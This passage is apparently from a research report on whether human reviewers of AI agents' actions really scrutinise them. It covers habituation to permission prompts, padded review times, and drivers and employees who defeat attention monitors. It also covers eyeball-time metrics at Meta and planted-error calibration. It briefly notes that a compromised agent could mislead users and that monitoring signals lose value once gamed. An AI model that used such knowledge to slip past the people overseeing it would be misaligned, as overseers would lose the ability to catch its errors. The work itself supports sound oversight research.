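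Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the plain and swipe versions and found lower rates for both. With the plain dialog, 28% noticed the change after one repetition and 15% after twenty. With the swipe, the share fell from 55% to 37%, a decline unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02, standard two-proportion test). Swiping still helped, but it did not prevent habituation in this replication.

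The same team then ran a new experiment in which mistakes appeared to cost money. The 1,236 participants saw dialogs naming the signer of a message and were supposed to open only messages signed by the University of Bonn. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost it all if they accepted a message signed by "Unknown". Everyone could claim the full bonus afterwards. The money at stake reduced the share of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Starting with twenty dialogs instead of one raised that share by 16 points without the swipe, but by only about one point with it.

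The two experiments therefore have conflicting results on how well swiping resists habituation. The second is closer to real permission prompts, because people could refuse at any time and dangerous messages kept appearing. But answering dialogs was still the main task, whereas a developer answers them while trying to do something else.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) found in an online experiment that people who had got used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked. A company that puts the same countdown on every permission prompt may therefore be teaching users to wait it out even when the prompt is important. Using the delay only for risky commands and making those prompts look different should reduce the problem,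 if software can identify which commands are risky.

### When waiting makes people read less

Waiting can also make people read less of an item. For *Please Continue to Hold*, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues paid 800 people in early 2010 to count how often the word "said" appeared in ten pages of *Ulysses*. Everyone waited ten seconds for the first page. One group then saw each later page immediately, while the other seven groups waited ten seconds for each one. Anyone could submit an answer without reading to the end.

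Of the people who had no further waits, 12.6% submitted an answer without viewing the whole text. When a progress bar labelled "Loading" appeared before each page, 26.4% did. The rate was no better (28.7%) when the label was "Performing security scan". It was lower (17.5%) among people who saw the security label after reading about viruses in online documents and how the scan protected against them.

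Egelman and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a security delay if they understand the reason for it. This is plausible, but a direct comparison of 28.7% and 17.5% falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 by the same test of two proportions). The harm from unexplained waiting is clearer. Across the six groups that waited without the matching explanation, 27% stopped early, more than twice the rate in the group without further waits. Some people may also have abandoned the task altogether, which the researchers could not record.

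People who did not have to wait also went back to earlier pages more often. They viewed an average of 19 pages, counting repeats, compared with 12 to 16 in the other groups, even though returning to a page never caused a second wait. If waiting has a similar effect on code review, a delay before each file could discourage the comparisons between files that reveal some faults.

A greyed-out approve button differs from these progress bars because the reviewer can read during the delay. But both make people wait, and people can shorten the wait by giving up on part of the task. A reviewer who faces a delay on each of 40 remaining prompts might set the software to stop prompting.

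### Waiting before the AI's advice appears

Making people wait for an AI system's advice can give them time to form their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such a wait as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before relying on the AI. Another design required people to make their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong) more than showing an explanation beside the advice did, but this does not establish how much a wait achieves by itself.

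The benefit was larger for people who scored high on Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People also tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chose the review screen its users preferred could therefore end up with worse decisions.

This approach only partly carries over to agents. If an AI system has reviewed a code change, the software can show the change first and the AI's verdict later. At a permission prompt, the reviewer is judging the agent's proposed command, so the software can't withhold it. It could withhold the agent's explanation, but the reviewer may need that to judge whether the command fits the task.

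*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats overreliance as a form of anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. On one account, they stop early because each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer less than the last. If so, giving people more time should reduce anchoring. The paper reports two online experiments. The first measured how different time allowances affected anchoring, and the second tested a strategy for allocating time based on the first experiment's results.

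Allocating time this way is more flexible than setting the same minimum for every item. It also gives reviewers time they can use, whereas a locked button only stops them from finishing. The two may have the same effect on someone rushing to meet a deadline, but a reviewer who has already decided to approve will not necessarily use the time to reconsider.

### What the seconds cost

By the 20th dialog in the repetition experiment, the delay added 5.6 seconds to the median response, the swipe 2.7 and retyping 11.7. Over 100 prompts, that would add roughly 9 minutes for the delay, 4.5 for the swipe and 20 for retyping.

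Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous and each design improves the catch rate as much as it improved noticing after 20 dialogs.

| Design | Added time per extra dangerous prompt caught | Cost at 2 cents a second |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight and delay | 2 hours | $143 |
| Swipe | 1.1 hours | $79 |
| Retype | 2.5 hours | $178 |

By this estimate, all three are worth using if a missed danger costs $1,000. The replication by Busse and colleagues implies that the swipe requires more time per extra catch, about 1.7 hours. None of these experiments used an agent's permission prompt. Real permission prompts would probably require even more time per extra catch, because recognising a dangerous command is harder than noticing an instruction.

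Irritation is harder to price. In the survey after Egelman and colleagues' experiment, 10% of respondents who had no further waits complained about speed, compared with between 26% and 47% in the groups that did. With an agent, an irritated user can often turn the prompts off. If a delay raises the catch rate from *c*₀ to *c*₁, but a share *x* of users respond by disabling prompts and so catch nothing, the delay does more harm than good once

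*x* > 1 − *c*₀ / *c*₁

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a delay raised that to 20%, the gain would disappear once about a third of users turned their prompts off. This is a realistic concern because users already bypass permission checks in many Claude Code sessions. If users instead switched to auto mode, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands, the delay could improve safety without making anyone more careful.

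### Recorded times under a minimum

A minimum time makes the log less informative about scrutiny, even when it makes some people more careful. In the repetition experiment, the median response time for the plain dialog fell from 10 seconds to 1.2 seconds as fewer people noticed the change. Someone monitoring those times would have had reason to worry. With the delay, 40% of people missed the change after 20 dialogs, but the median response time was 6.8 seconds, which looks like enough time to read a short status line.

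The hypothetical permission prompt from the discussion of very short decision times shows how much information a minimum review time removes. In that example, 60% of answers came from a fast group with a median of 1.5 seconds, and 40% came from a slow group with a median of 8 seconds. Suppose that anyone who would have answered before the minimum now answers as soon as the button unlocks.

| Minimum | Share of all answers given as the button unlocks | Share of those answers from the slow group |
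|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 66% | 10% |
| 10 seconds | 87% | 31% |

Without a minimum, a two-second answer has a 98% probability of belonging to the fast group. With a ten-second minimum, nearly nine answers in ten have almost the same recorded time, and almost a third of those come from people who would have taken longer than the fast group even without the minimum. Treating every answer at the minimum as careless would therefore be unfair to many reviewers.

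Response times well above the minimum also become harder to interpret. A reviewer who switches to another window during the wait may not return until 30 seconds after the prompt appeared, and the log would place this answer among the slowest. Some reviewers may also wait a little longer so that their times look natural. If a policy reports the share of reviews that met the minimum, that share will always be 100% because the software enforces the minimum.

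Software can preserve some of the lost information by recording what reviewers do before the button unlocks. A click on the greyed-out button after one second shows that the reviewer was ready to approve by then, and a switch to another window shows that they spent part of the wait elsewhere. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialogs, the delay began only when the cursor reached the risky option, so a log could record how long each person took before first trying to approve. The minimum delay would not affect that time unless people learned to start the delay early and read while it ran.

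## How reviewers respond when their review time is monitored

A locked approve button makes every reviewer wait. If an organisation only monitors review times, reviewers can reach the required time by inspecting the item for longer or by leaving the page open while they do something else, and the log records the same time in both cases.

Decision time carries some information about scrutiny as long as reviewers have no reason to distort it. Once short times have consequences, reviewers may want to lengthen the recorded time, whether or not they check more carefully. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

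### A model of padding

Suppose a reviewer would inspect an item for *t* seconds if nobody were monitoring, and a rule demands at least *T*. If idling costs nothing, the reviewer inspects for *t* seconds as before, idles until *T* and then approves. The log shows

recorded time = max(*t*, *T*)

Under a 30-second minimum, reviewers who would inspect for 2, 10 or 29 seconds all have recorded times of 30 seconds. Recorded times still distinguish a 40-second review from a 60-second one, but the rule was aimed at faster reviewers.

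Idling is usually less of a burden than inspecting, but it still tends to be a burden, because a reviewer who sits in front of a finished page is bored and gets nothing else done. Let *c* be the burden of a second of inspecting and *i* the smaller burden of a second of idling. When a reviewer has to spend *T* seconds anyway, each extra second of inspecting within that time replaces a second of idling, so it adds a burden of only *c* − *i* instead of *c*. A reviewer who cares at all about finding faults will therefore inspect more under the rule.

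The random-search model from inspection research gives an idea of how much more. In that model, the value of another second shrinks in proportion to exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the mean search time, and the reviewer stops when this value falls to the cost of the second. Lowering the cost from *c* to *c* − *i* postpones that point by

extra inspection = *τ* · ln(*c* / (*c* − *i*))

or until *T*, if that comes first. The table applies this to a reviewer who would inspect for 5 seconds without the 30-second rule. As in the earlier examples, the mean search time is 10 seconds, and an inspector who finds a fault recognises it 80% of the time.

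| Cost of idling compared with inspecting | Time inspecting | Time idling | Recorded time | Chance of catching a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 30 seconds | 31% |
| Half | 11.9 seconds | 18.1 seconds | 30 seconds | 56% |
| 90% | 28 seconds | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 75% |

The effect of a time rule therefore depends on what else the reviewer could be doing.

### Bunching at the threshold

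In all three cases, the model predicts that many recorded times will be exactly *T*. Economists call this bunching and use it to study taxpayers whose reported incomes cluster at a tax threshold. The table shows an invented log of 1,000 reviews before a 30-second rule and 1,000 similar reviews after it.

| Recorded time | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 730 | 130 |
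| 30 to 32 seconds | 30 | 610 |
| Over 32 seconds | 240 | 260 |

The excess mass is the number of reviews at the threshold beyond the number expected without the rule, here 610 − 30 = 580. There are 600 fewer reviews below the threshold, so the rule lengthened about 82% of the reviews that would have been too short. Nearly all of the lengthened reviews ended within two seconds of the threshold.

An organisation with no log from before the rule can still estimate the excess mass by fitting a smooth curve to the times above 32 seconds and extending it down to 30. But it can't use the curve to estimate how short the lengthened reviews would have been. In tax data, the distortion stays close to the threshold because taxpayers far from it seldom find it worthwhile to move there. But when idling has no drawback for reviewers, even one who would have taken one second can wait for 30, so the rule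 distorts every time below the threshold.

Excess mass counts all the reviews that responded to the rule, including both those that people padded and those where a conscientious reviewer kept inspecting until the clock reached 30. However, if the rule had made people more careful in general, more of them should have gone well past 30 seconds, because some items take longer to become clear than others. Self-reported times need extra caution, since people favour round numbers and can create a spike at ten minutes without any rule.

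### Open pages, simulated typing and steering-wheel devices

The evidence that people pad their times or fake activity varies a lot in quality. In the most familiar example, which is anecdotal, employees taking compulsory online training open a timed page, do something else until the timer runs out, and then click "next". Anecdotes do not show how common this is, but it is plausible because idling has almost no downside for these employees.

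In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment management unit over allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to regulatory disclosures quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024). These are the employer's allegations, not admissions by the employees, and they don't measure how many others did the same without the bank noticing.

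Simulated typing would defeat the idle cut-offs that logging systems use to estimate active time. Under the five-second cut-off in Epic's health record system, a device that pressed a harmless key every four seconds would make the whole day count as active time. Software can imitate more than typing. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found that timing and behaviour checks in online surveys were worse than open-text answers at separating AI agents from people.

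Some drivers have been able to buy a device that defeats their car's attention monitor. Partially automated cars steer within a lane but need the driver to keep watching the road, and many check this by sensing hands on the wheel. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, which blocked the hands-on-wheel warnings in Tesla cars. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY*, the seller marketed it as a "nag reduction device". The order is evidence that the product was on sale, but not of how many drivers used it or what they did while it was attached.

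### Drivers who learned the timing of the reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) measured how 14 people adapted to a Tesla Model 3's attention monitor over a month of driving. None of them had used partial automation before. The monitor treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none for a while, the car displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled the partial automation for the rest of the trip. A slight nudge of the wheel stopped the sequence.

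IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes research that the insurer-funded institute led. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. Video showed that they also looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder. After a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again sooner.

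A safety manager who saw only the escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive. The monitor also gave false alarms. About half of the 3,858 reminders appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

The study was small, and the fall in escalations rests on only 72 events, 12 of which were lockouts of the same driver. It also had no comparison group without reminders. The researchers coded the video only around the reminders, so the results do not show how attention changed over whole trips. Some of the extra distraction may have come from growing trust in the car, since two of the three groups in a separate study of Volvo's system also became more distracted during their month of driving. But trust alone would not explain why drivers got faster at stopping the reminders.

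A time threshold for approvals gives reviewers the same opportunity to learn, and they would soon know how long to wait, especially if a warning appeared each time they approved too quickly.

### Time budgets and early sign-off

Speed targets push reviewers to record less time. A reviewer who needs longer than the target allows must either cut the inspection short or leave part of it unrecorded.

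When their hours are monitored, some financial auditors cut work short and others record less time than they spent. An accounting firm gives each part of an audit a budget of hours, and staff record the hours they spend. Suppose a step needs ten hours and the budget allows eight. One auditor stops after eight hours and signs the step off unfinished, which researchers call premature sign-off. Another works ten hours but records eight, which is called under-reporting. Both records show eight hours and a signed-off step, even though only the second auditor finished the work.

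Most of the evidence is what auditors admit or perceive. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff at the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms, and concluded that premature sign-off was "not uncommon" but did not appear to be frequent. Respondents probably understated it, since it is a breach of professional duty.

Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues cite a survey by Willett and Page, published in 1996, which asked British auditors why they would consider irregular methods that could lead to premature sign-off. Budget pressure was a reason for 60.5%, unimportant work for 41.1% and boring work for 30.3%. These figures don't show how many auditors actually signed off early. Skipping unimportant work breaks the rules, but it may improve the audit if the auditor spends the time saved on a riskier step.

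*Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* draws on interviews with partners and senior staff at the Big Four audit firms. It identifies six ways of manipulating time records, which differ in their motives and in their consequences for the auditor and the firm. Under-reporting is likely to keep budgets too low, because an unrealistic budget looks adequate if a firm sets next year's budget from this year's recorded hours. Arnold and colleagues also cite a New Zealand study in which half the respondents blamed tight budgets on pressure over fees, which suggests that many budgets reflect what clients will pay rather than how long the work takes.

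The strongest evidence that speed pressure reduces scrutiny comes from US patent examiners, who granted more applications as promotions cut their allotted hours. Code reviewers could respond in either of the ways the auditors did. A reviewer with a four-hour deadline might skim a change and approve it, or read it carefully in an editor and open the review page only to click "approve". In either case, the reviewer would spend very little time on the page.

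### Meta's "eyeball time"

A company that wants faster reviews therefore needs a way to notice if reviewers start inspecting less. Meta (2022) describes an attempt to do this. In early 2021, the median change at the company waited a few hours for review, but the slowest quarter could take up to a day. Engineers whose slowest changes waited longer were less satisfied with code review, so the company tried to shorten those waits.

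Meta worried that a focus on speed would encourage rubber-stamping, so as a safeguard it also measured "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. It expected more rubber-stamping to make this time fall. That holds as long as reviewers don't leave pages open, but the time could also fall for a harmless reason, such as assigning changes to people who already know the code.

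One of the new features offered reviewers another change as soon as they finished one, much as a video streaming service starts the next episode. Daily review actions rose by 17%. This feature seems more likely than most to encourage hurried approvals, but Meta's post gives no eyeball time for it or for any of the other features it describes.

Better figures are available for NudgeBot, which messages reviewers about changes that have been waiting for more than a day. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of the company's research paper, describes a 28-day trial with about 15,000 developers who had the bot and 16,000 who didn't. Time in review fell by 6.8%, and the share of changes that took more than three days to close fell by 11.9%. Eyeball time did not fall significantly in this trial or in the later trial of reviewer assignment by Rigby and colleagues.

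These results are fairly reassuring, but an average can hide a group of reviewers who began to rubber-stamp. The summary of the NudgeBot trial also includes no measure of the defects that reviewers missed.

Reviewers also had little reason to pad their eyeball time. Meta describes using it to compare groups in experiments on new features, not to judge individual reviewers, and Goodhart's law applies most strongly when the people who produce a number also face consequences for it.

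Two years later, Meta treated an increase in the same measure as a regression. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a fix. In a randomised trial in late 2024, time spent looking at changes rose by 6.7% (the paper's text gives 5.5%) because reviewers were checking the AI's fixes. Meta then collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens but left them visible to the people who had written the changes. In a second trial, the increase was no longer significant.

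The decision was defensible because the tool was meant to help authors, who still decided whether to accept each fix. But it saved time partly by reducing how long people spent checking AI-written code. A rise in eyeball time can be good or bad depending on what reviewers are looking at, which the metric does not measure.

More recent trials show that viewing time is only loosely connected to other signs of a thorough review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports two experiments on changes that a model had rated as likely to cause failures. In the first, the software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge a change without approval from a suitable expert. The second kept that process but chose the extra reviewer by a new method.

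| Measure | Extra reviewer and warning | New method of choosing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the trial | 15,794 | 5,372 |
| Eyeball time | +0.97% | +10.79% |
| Number of comments | +6.18% | No significant change |
| Changes the author abandoned | +13.09% | No significant change |
| Changes whose final version was rated low-risk | +9.56% | No significant change |

In the first experiment, comments and risk ratings improved while eyeball time hardly changed, even though another person had joined the review. In the second, eyeball time rose by more than a tenth, with no detectable change in the other three measures. The second experiment was a third the size of the first, so it could have missed modest effects. Still, someone who had only the eyeball times would have concluded that the second intervention, not the first, made reviews more thorough.

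The risk ratings are also subject to Goodhart's law, because authors could avoid the extra approval by reworking a change until its score fell below the threshold. The new version may be safer, or it may only have a lower score. The study does not report whether the changes caused fewer failures.

By then, Paraspatki and colleagues were tracking eyeball time but using the total time from publication to merging as the safeguard instead. Eyeball time was also used to train the new method of choosing reviewers, where 35% of a candidate's score in the training data came from how long they had spent looking at the author's earlier changes. A reviewer's viewing time could therefore affect which reviews they received later, which gives individuals at least a slight reason to care about it.

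Many code changes at Meta no longer have any viewing time to measure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically approves low-risk changes, some without any human review. Meta built it because AI tools had helped raise changes per developer by 51% in a year, and people were reviewing a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

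Adams and colleagues judge safety by results, which nobody can improve by leaving a page open. Engineers reversed the changes reviewed by the automated system a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These ratios do not show that the system reviews better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble.

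### When monitoring makes people more careful

Monitoring can also increase real effort, as it apparently did when Swiss endoscopists learned that nurses were timing them and began to find adenomas in more patients. The padding model suggests why colonoscopy might differ from online training. A doctor who is holding an endoscope inside a patient can't do other work, so idling is nearly as burdensome as inspecting. Reviewers at a computer can do other things while the clock runs, so a time rule should increase their effort less unless they expect someone to check the quality of their work too.

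Neither longer recorded times nor full compliance with the rule can show whether reviewers are inspecting more or just idling. That requires a measure that idling does not change, most directly the catch rate for planted errors. In the model, a reviewer who pads the time by idling still catches 31% of faults, while one who finds idling nearly as burdensome as inspecting goes from 31% to 75%. About 65 planted errors before the rule and 65 after it would usually be enough to detect even a rise from 31% to 56%.

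A comparison group would make this evidence more convincing. Reviewers who already took longer than the minimum can serve as one, because they already met the rule. If their catch rate rises as much as everyone else's, the cause is probably something other than the extra seconds. For example, the planted errors may have become easier to catch, or reviewers may have heard about them. Introducing the rule in randomly chosen teams first would give a better comparison, since slow and fast reviewers may differ in other ways.

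Interaction records can help show how reviewers used the added time. If the review page sat behind another window for most of it, they were probably padding their review time. If they opened related files or ran a test, they were probably inspecting the work. If the page stayed in view but didn't move, they could have been doing either. These records become less useful once reviewers know which actions count, as the steering-wheel sensor did when drivers discovered that a nudge was enough to register.

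The Tesla drivers adapted over several weeks, so a catch rate measured in the first days of a new rule may reflect extra care that fades as reviewers learn what the monitor detects. Planting more errors a few months later would show whether the improvement had lasted.

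## Turning review signals into an estimate of missed errors

Planted errors can also show how informative a signal such as decision time is. To calibrate the signal, an organisation compares review records for known errors that reviewers caught with records for those they missed. It also needs records for items known to be correct, because a signal that appears just as often on those does not help identify errors.

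Suppose an organisation flags approvals that took less than a set time, in order to find those that nobody read. The flag's sensitivity is the share of unread approvals it marks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other approvals it marks. Sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an approval was unread.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of approvals are unread, and the flag marks 60% of those and 8% of the rest. Out of 1,000 approvals, the numbers are

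| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Read | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 106 flagged approvals (28%) were unread. Reviews were flagged for 60% of unread approvals and 8% of read ones, a likelihood ratio of 7.5, so a flag raises the odds that an approval was unread from 1:19 to 7.5:19. If half of all approvals were unread, 88% of the flagged ones would be unread.

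*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from academic publishing. A conference checks 20,000 submissions for prohibited use of AI, and its detector finds 80% of violations. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 160 violations and 990 submissions that followed the rules. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut the 990 to 198, if the detector still found as many violations.

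### From unread approvals to missed errors

Most unread approvals do no harm, because most items are sound. Suppose one item in 500 is faulty, and reviewers who read an item catch 80% of faults. Out of 100,000 approvals, the 5,000 unread ones then contain about 10 faults, and the 95,000 read ones contain about 38 that reviewers missed. The flag marks 6 of the 10 and 3 of the 38. Rechecking all 10,600 flagged approvals would therefore mean looking at nearly 1,200 items for each missed fault, and would leave 39 of the 48 faults unexamined. The flag's likelihood ratio for missed faults is only about 1.8.

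Real signals may do even worse, since the airport screeners and the programmers judging assertions took about as long over mistaken approvals as over correct ones. Times differed more between catches and misses, but catches end in rejection, so they are not among the approvals a supervisor has to sort. A calibration study should therefore compare misses with correct approvals as well as with catches.

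An organisation can estimate how many errors reviewers missed without knowing which approvals contain them. If reviewers catch a share *c* of planted errors and reject *R* real ones over the same period, then

estimated missed errors = *R* · (1 − *c*) / *c*

If reviewers catch 44% of planted errors and reject 20 real ones, they have missed an estimated 25 or so real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. In *EduPanel*, the overall detection rate was 44%, but it was 29% for ratings that were off by two points, 41% for those off by three and 55% for those off by four. If 70% of real errors were off by two points, 20% by three and 10% by four, the catch rate for real errors would be 34%, and the same 20 rejections would imply about 39 missed errors.

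The planted items also need answers that are beyond dispute. In the browser game about approving an agent's commands, 45.9% of players let the agent read a shell configuration file, which the game counted as a threat. scalex.dev acknowledges that the file is harmless for developers who keep no passwords in it. In 59% of cases, players also blocked a safe command that pointed the package manager at an internal server, an error that a study counting only threats would have missed.

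Calibration requires a large sample of errors. For example, if a flag marks 30 of 50 unread approvals, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The study of 1,053 testers would be large enough for a good estimate if Anthropic published the decision times.

### Adjusting for the item and the reviewer

A fixed cut-off applies the same threshold to a short command and a long code change. A better flag compares the recorded time with the expected time for that item. Suppose past records show that review time doubles when a change quadruples in length, and that a 25-line change typically takes 30 seconds. A 400-line change should then take 120 seconds. An approval after 24 seconds is 80% of the expected time for the short change but only 20% for the long one.

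Length is only a rough substitute for difficulty, and past records may include a lot of careless reviewing. If nobody reads long changes properly, the expected time for them will be too short and the flag will seldom mark them. Fitting the expected times to reviewers who are good at catching planted errors would reduce this problem.

Comparing reviewers with their own usual speed avoids penalising experts for being quick, but it can't detect someone who has never been careful. It can also miss a gradual decline in care if the baseline keeps moving. A reviewer who gets 3% faster every week is only about 7% faster than their average over the previous four weeks, yet after a year they spend a fifth of their original time on each item. A fixed baseline, from a period when the reviewer caught most planted errors, would reveal the change. Planting more errors could then show whether the reviewer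 had become careless or more skilled.

### Combining time with other records

Reviewers also leave records of what they opened, edited, rejected or asked about. If two signals are independent among both the read and the unread approvals, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose reviewers leave a relevant file unopened in 70% of unread approvals and 35% of read ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a fast approval was also made without opening the file, the combined ratio would be 15, and the probability that it was unread would rise from 28% to 44%.

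However, the two signals are unlikely to be independent, because leaving a file closed saves time even for a reviewer who has read everything else. Suppose calibration finds both signals in 50% of unread approvals and 6% of the others. The combined ratio is then 8.3 and the probability that an approval with both signals was unread is 30%, so checking for the closed file adds almost nothing. It is therefore safer to measure how often the signals occur together than to multiply their separate ratios.

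*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared records of how people worked with the chatbot errors they left in their answers. Its 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with the help of a chatbot that gave plausible but false information. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers scored overreliance by how much the false information affected each person's answers, then used software to group similar stretches of activity.

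In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times, sometimes edited the text afterwards, and tended to scroll through the task before starting. But in the equipment task, one small group with high overreliance paused for a long time before questioning the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway, so a rule based on time alone would have counted their pause as a sign of careful checking.

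The link with copying is partly automatic, because pasting a paragraph that contains a false ticket price puts that price into the answer. The patterns also varied by task, so a signal calibrated on trip planning may not work on code review. Liu and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards real-time detection. An alarm based on these patterns would still need to be tested on people and tasks outside the study.

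### Calibrating again once reviewers know

A calibration done in secret stops being valid once reviewers learn what the flag measures. Suppose that reviewers in the first example still leave 5% of approvals unread, but most now wait before clicking. The flag now marks 10% of unread approvals instead of 60%, and 5% of the others instead of 8%. Flags fall by half, from 10.6% of approvals to about 5.3%, which looks like an improvement even though reviewers read no more than before. Only about one flag in ten is now correct.

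The old calibration can sometimes reveal that it has expired. If *q* is the share of approvals flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the estimated share of unread approvals is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the original figures, this gives the correct 5%. Using the old *s* and *f* after reviewers have adapted gives about −5%, which is impossible. A smaller change in behaviour would produce a wrong but plausible estimate, so the organisation needs new planted errors to check. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, and the catch rate will then overstate how well they catch real ones.

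### Proposals for monitoring reviewers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose two warning signs based on time. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or review time may not rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree less often over time and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Their position paper does not test these proposals.

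Earlier experiments cast doubt on the first warning sign. The students who saw many prescribing alerts became a third faster without becoming noticeably less accurate, so they could have triggered a false alarm. The open-source reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* might not have triggered the warning, because their median latency rose.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors and giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Acting on a missed error is easier to justify than acting on review time, because the organisation knows the reviewer missed something. But one miss is weak evidence that a reviewer has become less careful, since attentive reviewers miss errors too.

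*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks classify their agents partly by review records. An agent belongs to tier T2 if a person approves every material action, such as each entry a loan agent writes to the bank's systems, and the logs show that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent belongs to T3, whatever the software settings require. T3 is the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they need it.

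Reviewers can also make few edits and rejections because the agent is good, so it helps that Hsu and colleagues would also insert harmless but incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect and measure how many of them reviewers catch. They say the thresholds still need field validation. They also leave open which log patterns show careful review and whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A bank that wanted to keep its T2 rating would also have a reason to make reviewers wait before approving.

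*Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, proposes a check that users can't pass just by waiting. Users type a prediction of what the agent is about to do, which is compared with what it does. The study plants faults, including hidden changes to a command's settings and misleading summaries. It compares the predictions with ordinary approval prompts and with questions written by the agent, which a compromised agent could use to mislead the user. It counts both the faults people catch and the clean requests they wrongly flag, so it could produce a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate. Sabri also describes a pilot in high school computer science classes. Neither abstract reports results.

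### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as meaning that overseers should be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong), interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. Article 14 does not set a minimum review time.

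Dutch guidance comes closest to specifying how long a review should take. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision still falls under that rule if a person merely rubber-stamps the output. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that human intervention becomes less meaningful as assessors get less time, but that "there is no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. It tells organisations to ask how long assessors usually have, how many cases they handle a day and whether they have a quota. It also suggests going through the process with assessors several times to estimate how long a decision takes. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's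 *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

Organisations may also have to prove that their reviewers actually check cases. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, says the regulator was concerned that people did not always intervene meaningfully after its software had selected a case, or that the tax authority could not yet show that they did. A log of review times could help address such a concern, but a record of how many planted errors reviewers caught would be stronger evidence.

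UK law changed in February 2026 to allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and the definition does not mention time. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says the test is whether a person is actively and genuinely involved and has the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. A reviewer can have that authority and never use it, so organisations need evidence of what reviewers do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

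### Limits on monitoring staff

Under the GDPR, a log that identifies a reviewer is personal data. The employer needs a lawful basis for collecting it, should collect no more than the purpose requires and cannot freely reuse it for other purposes, such as ranking staff for promotion. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. National law can add limits. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

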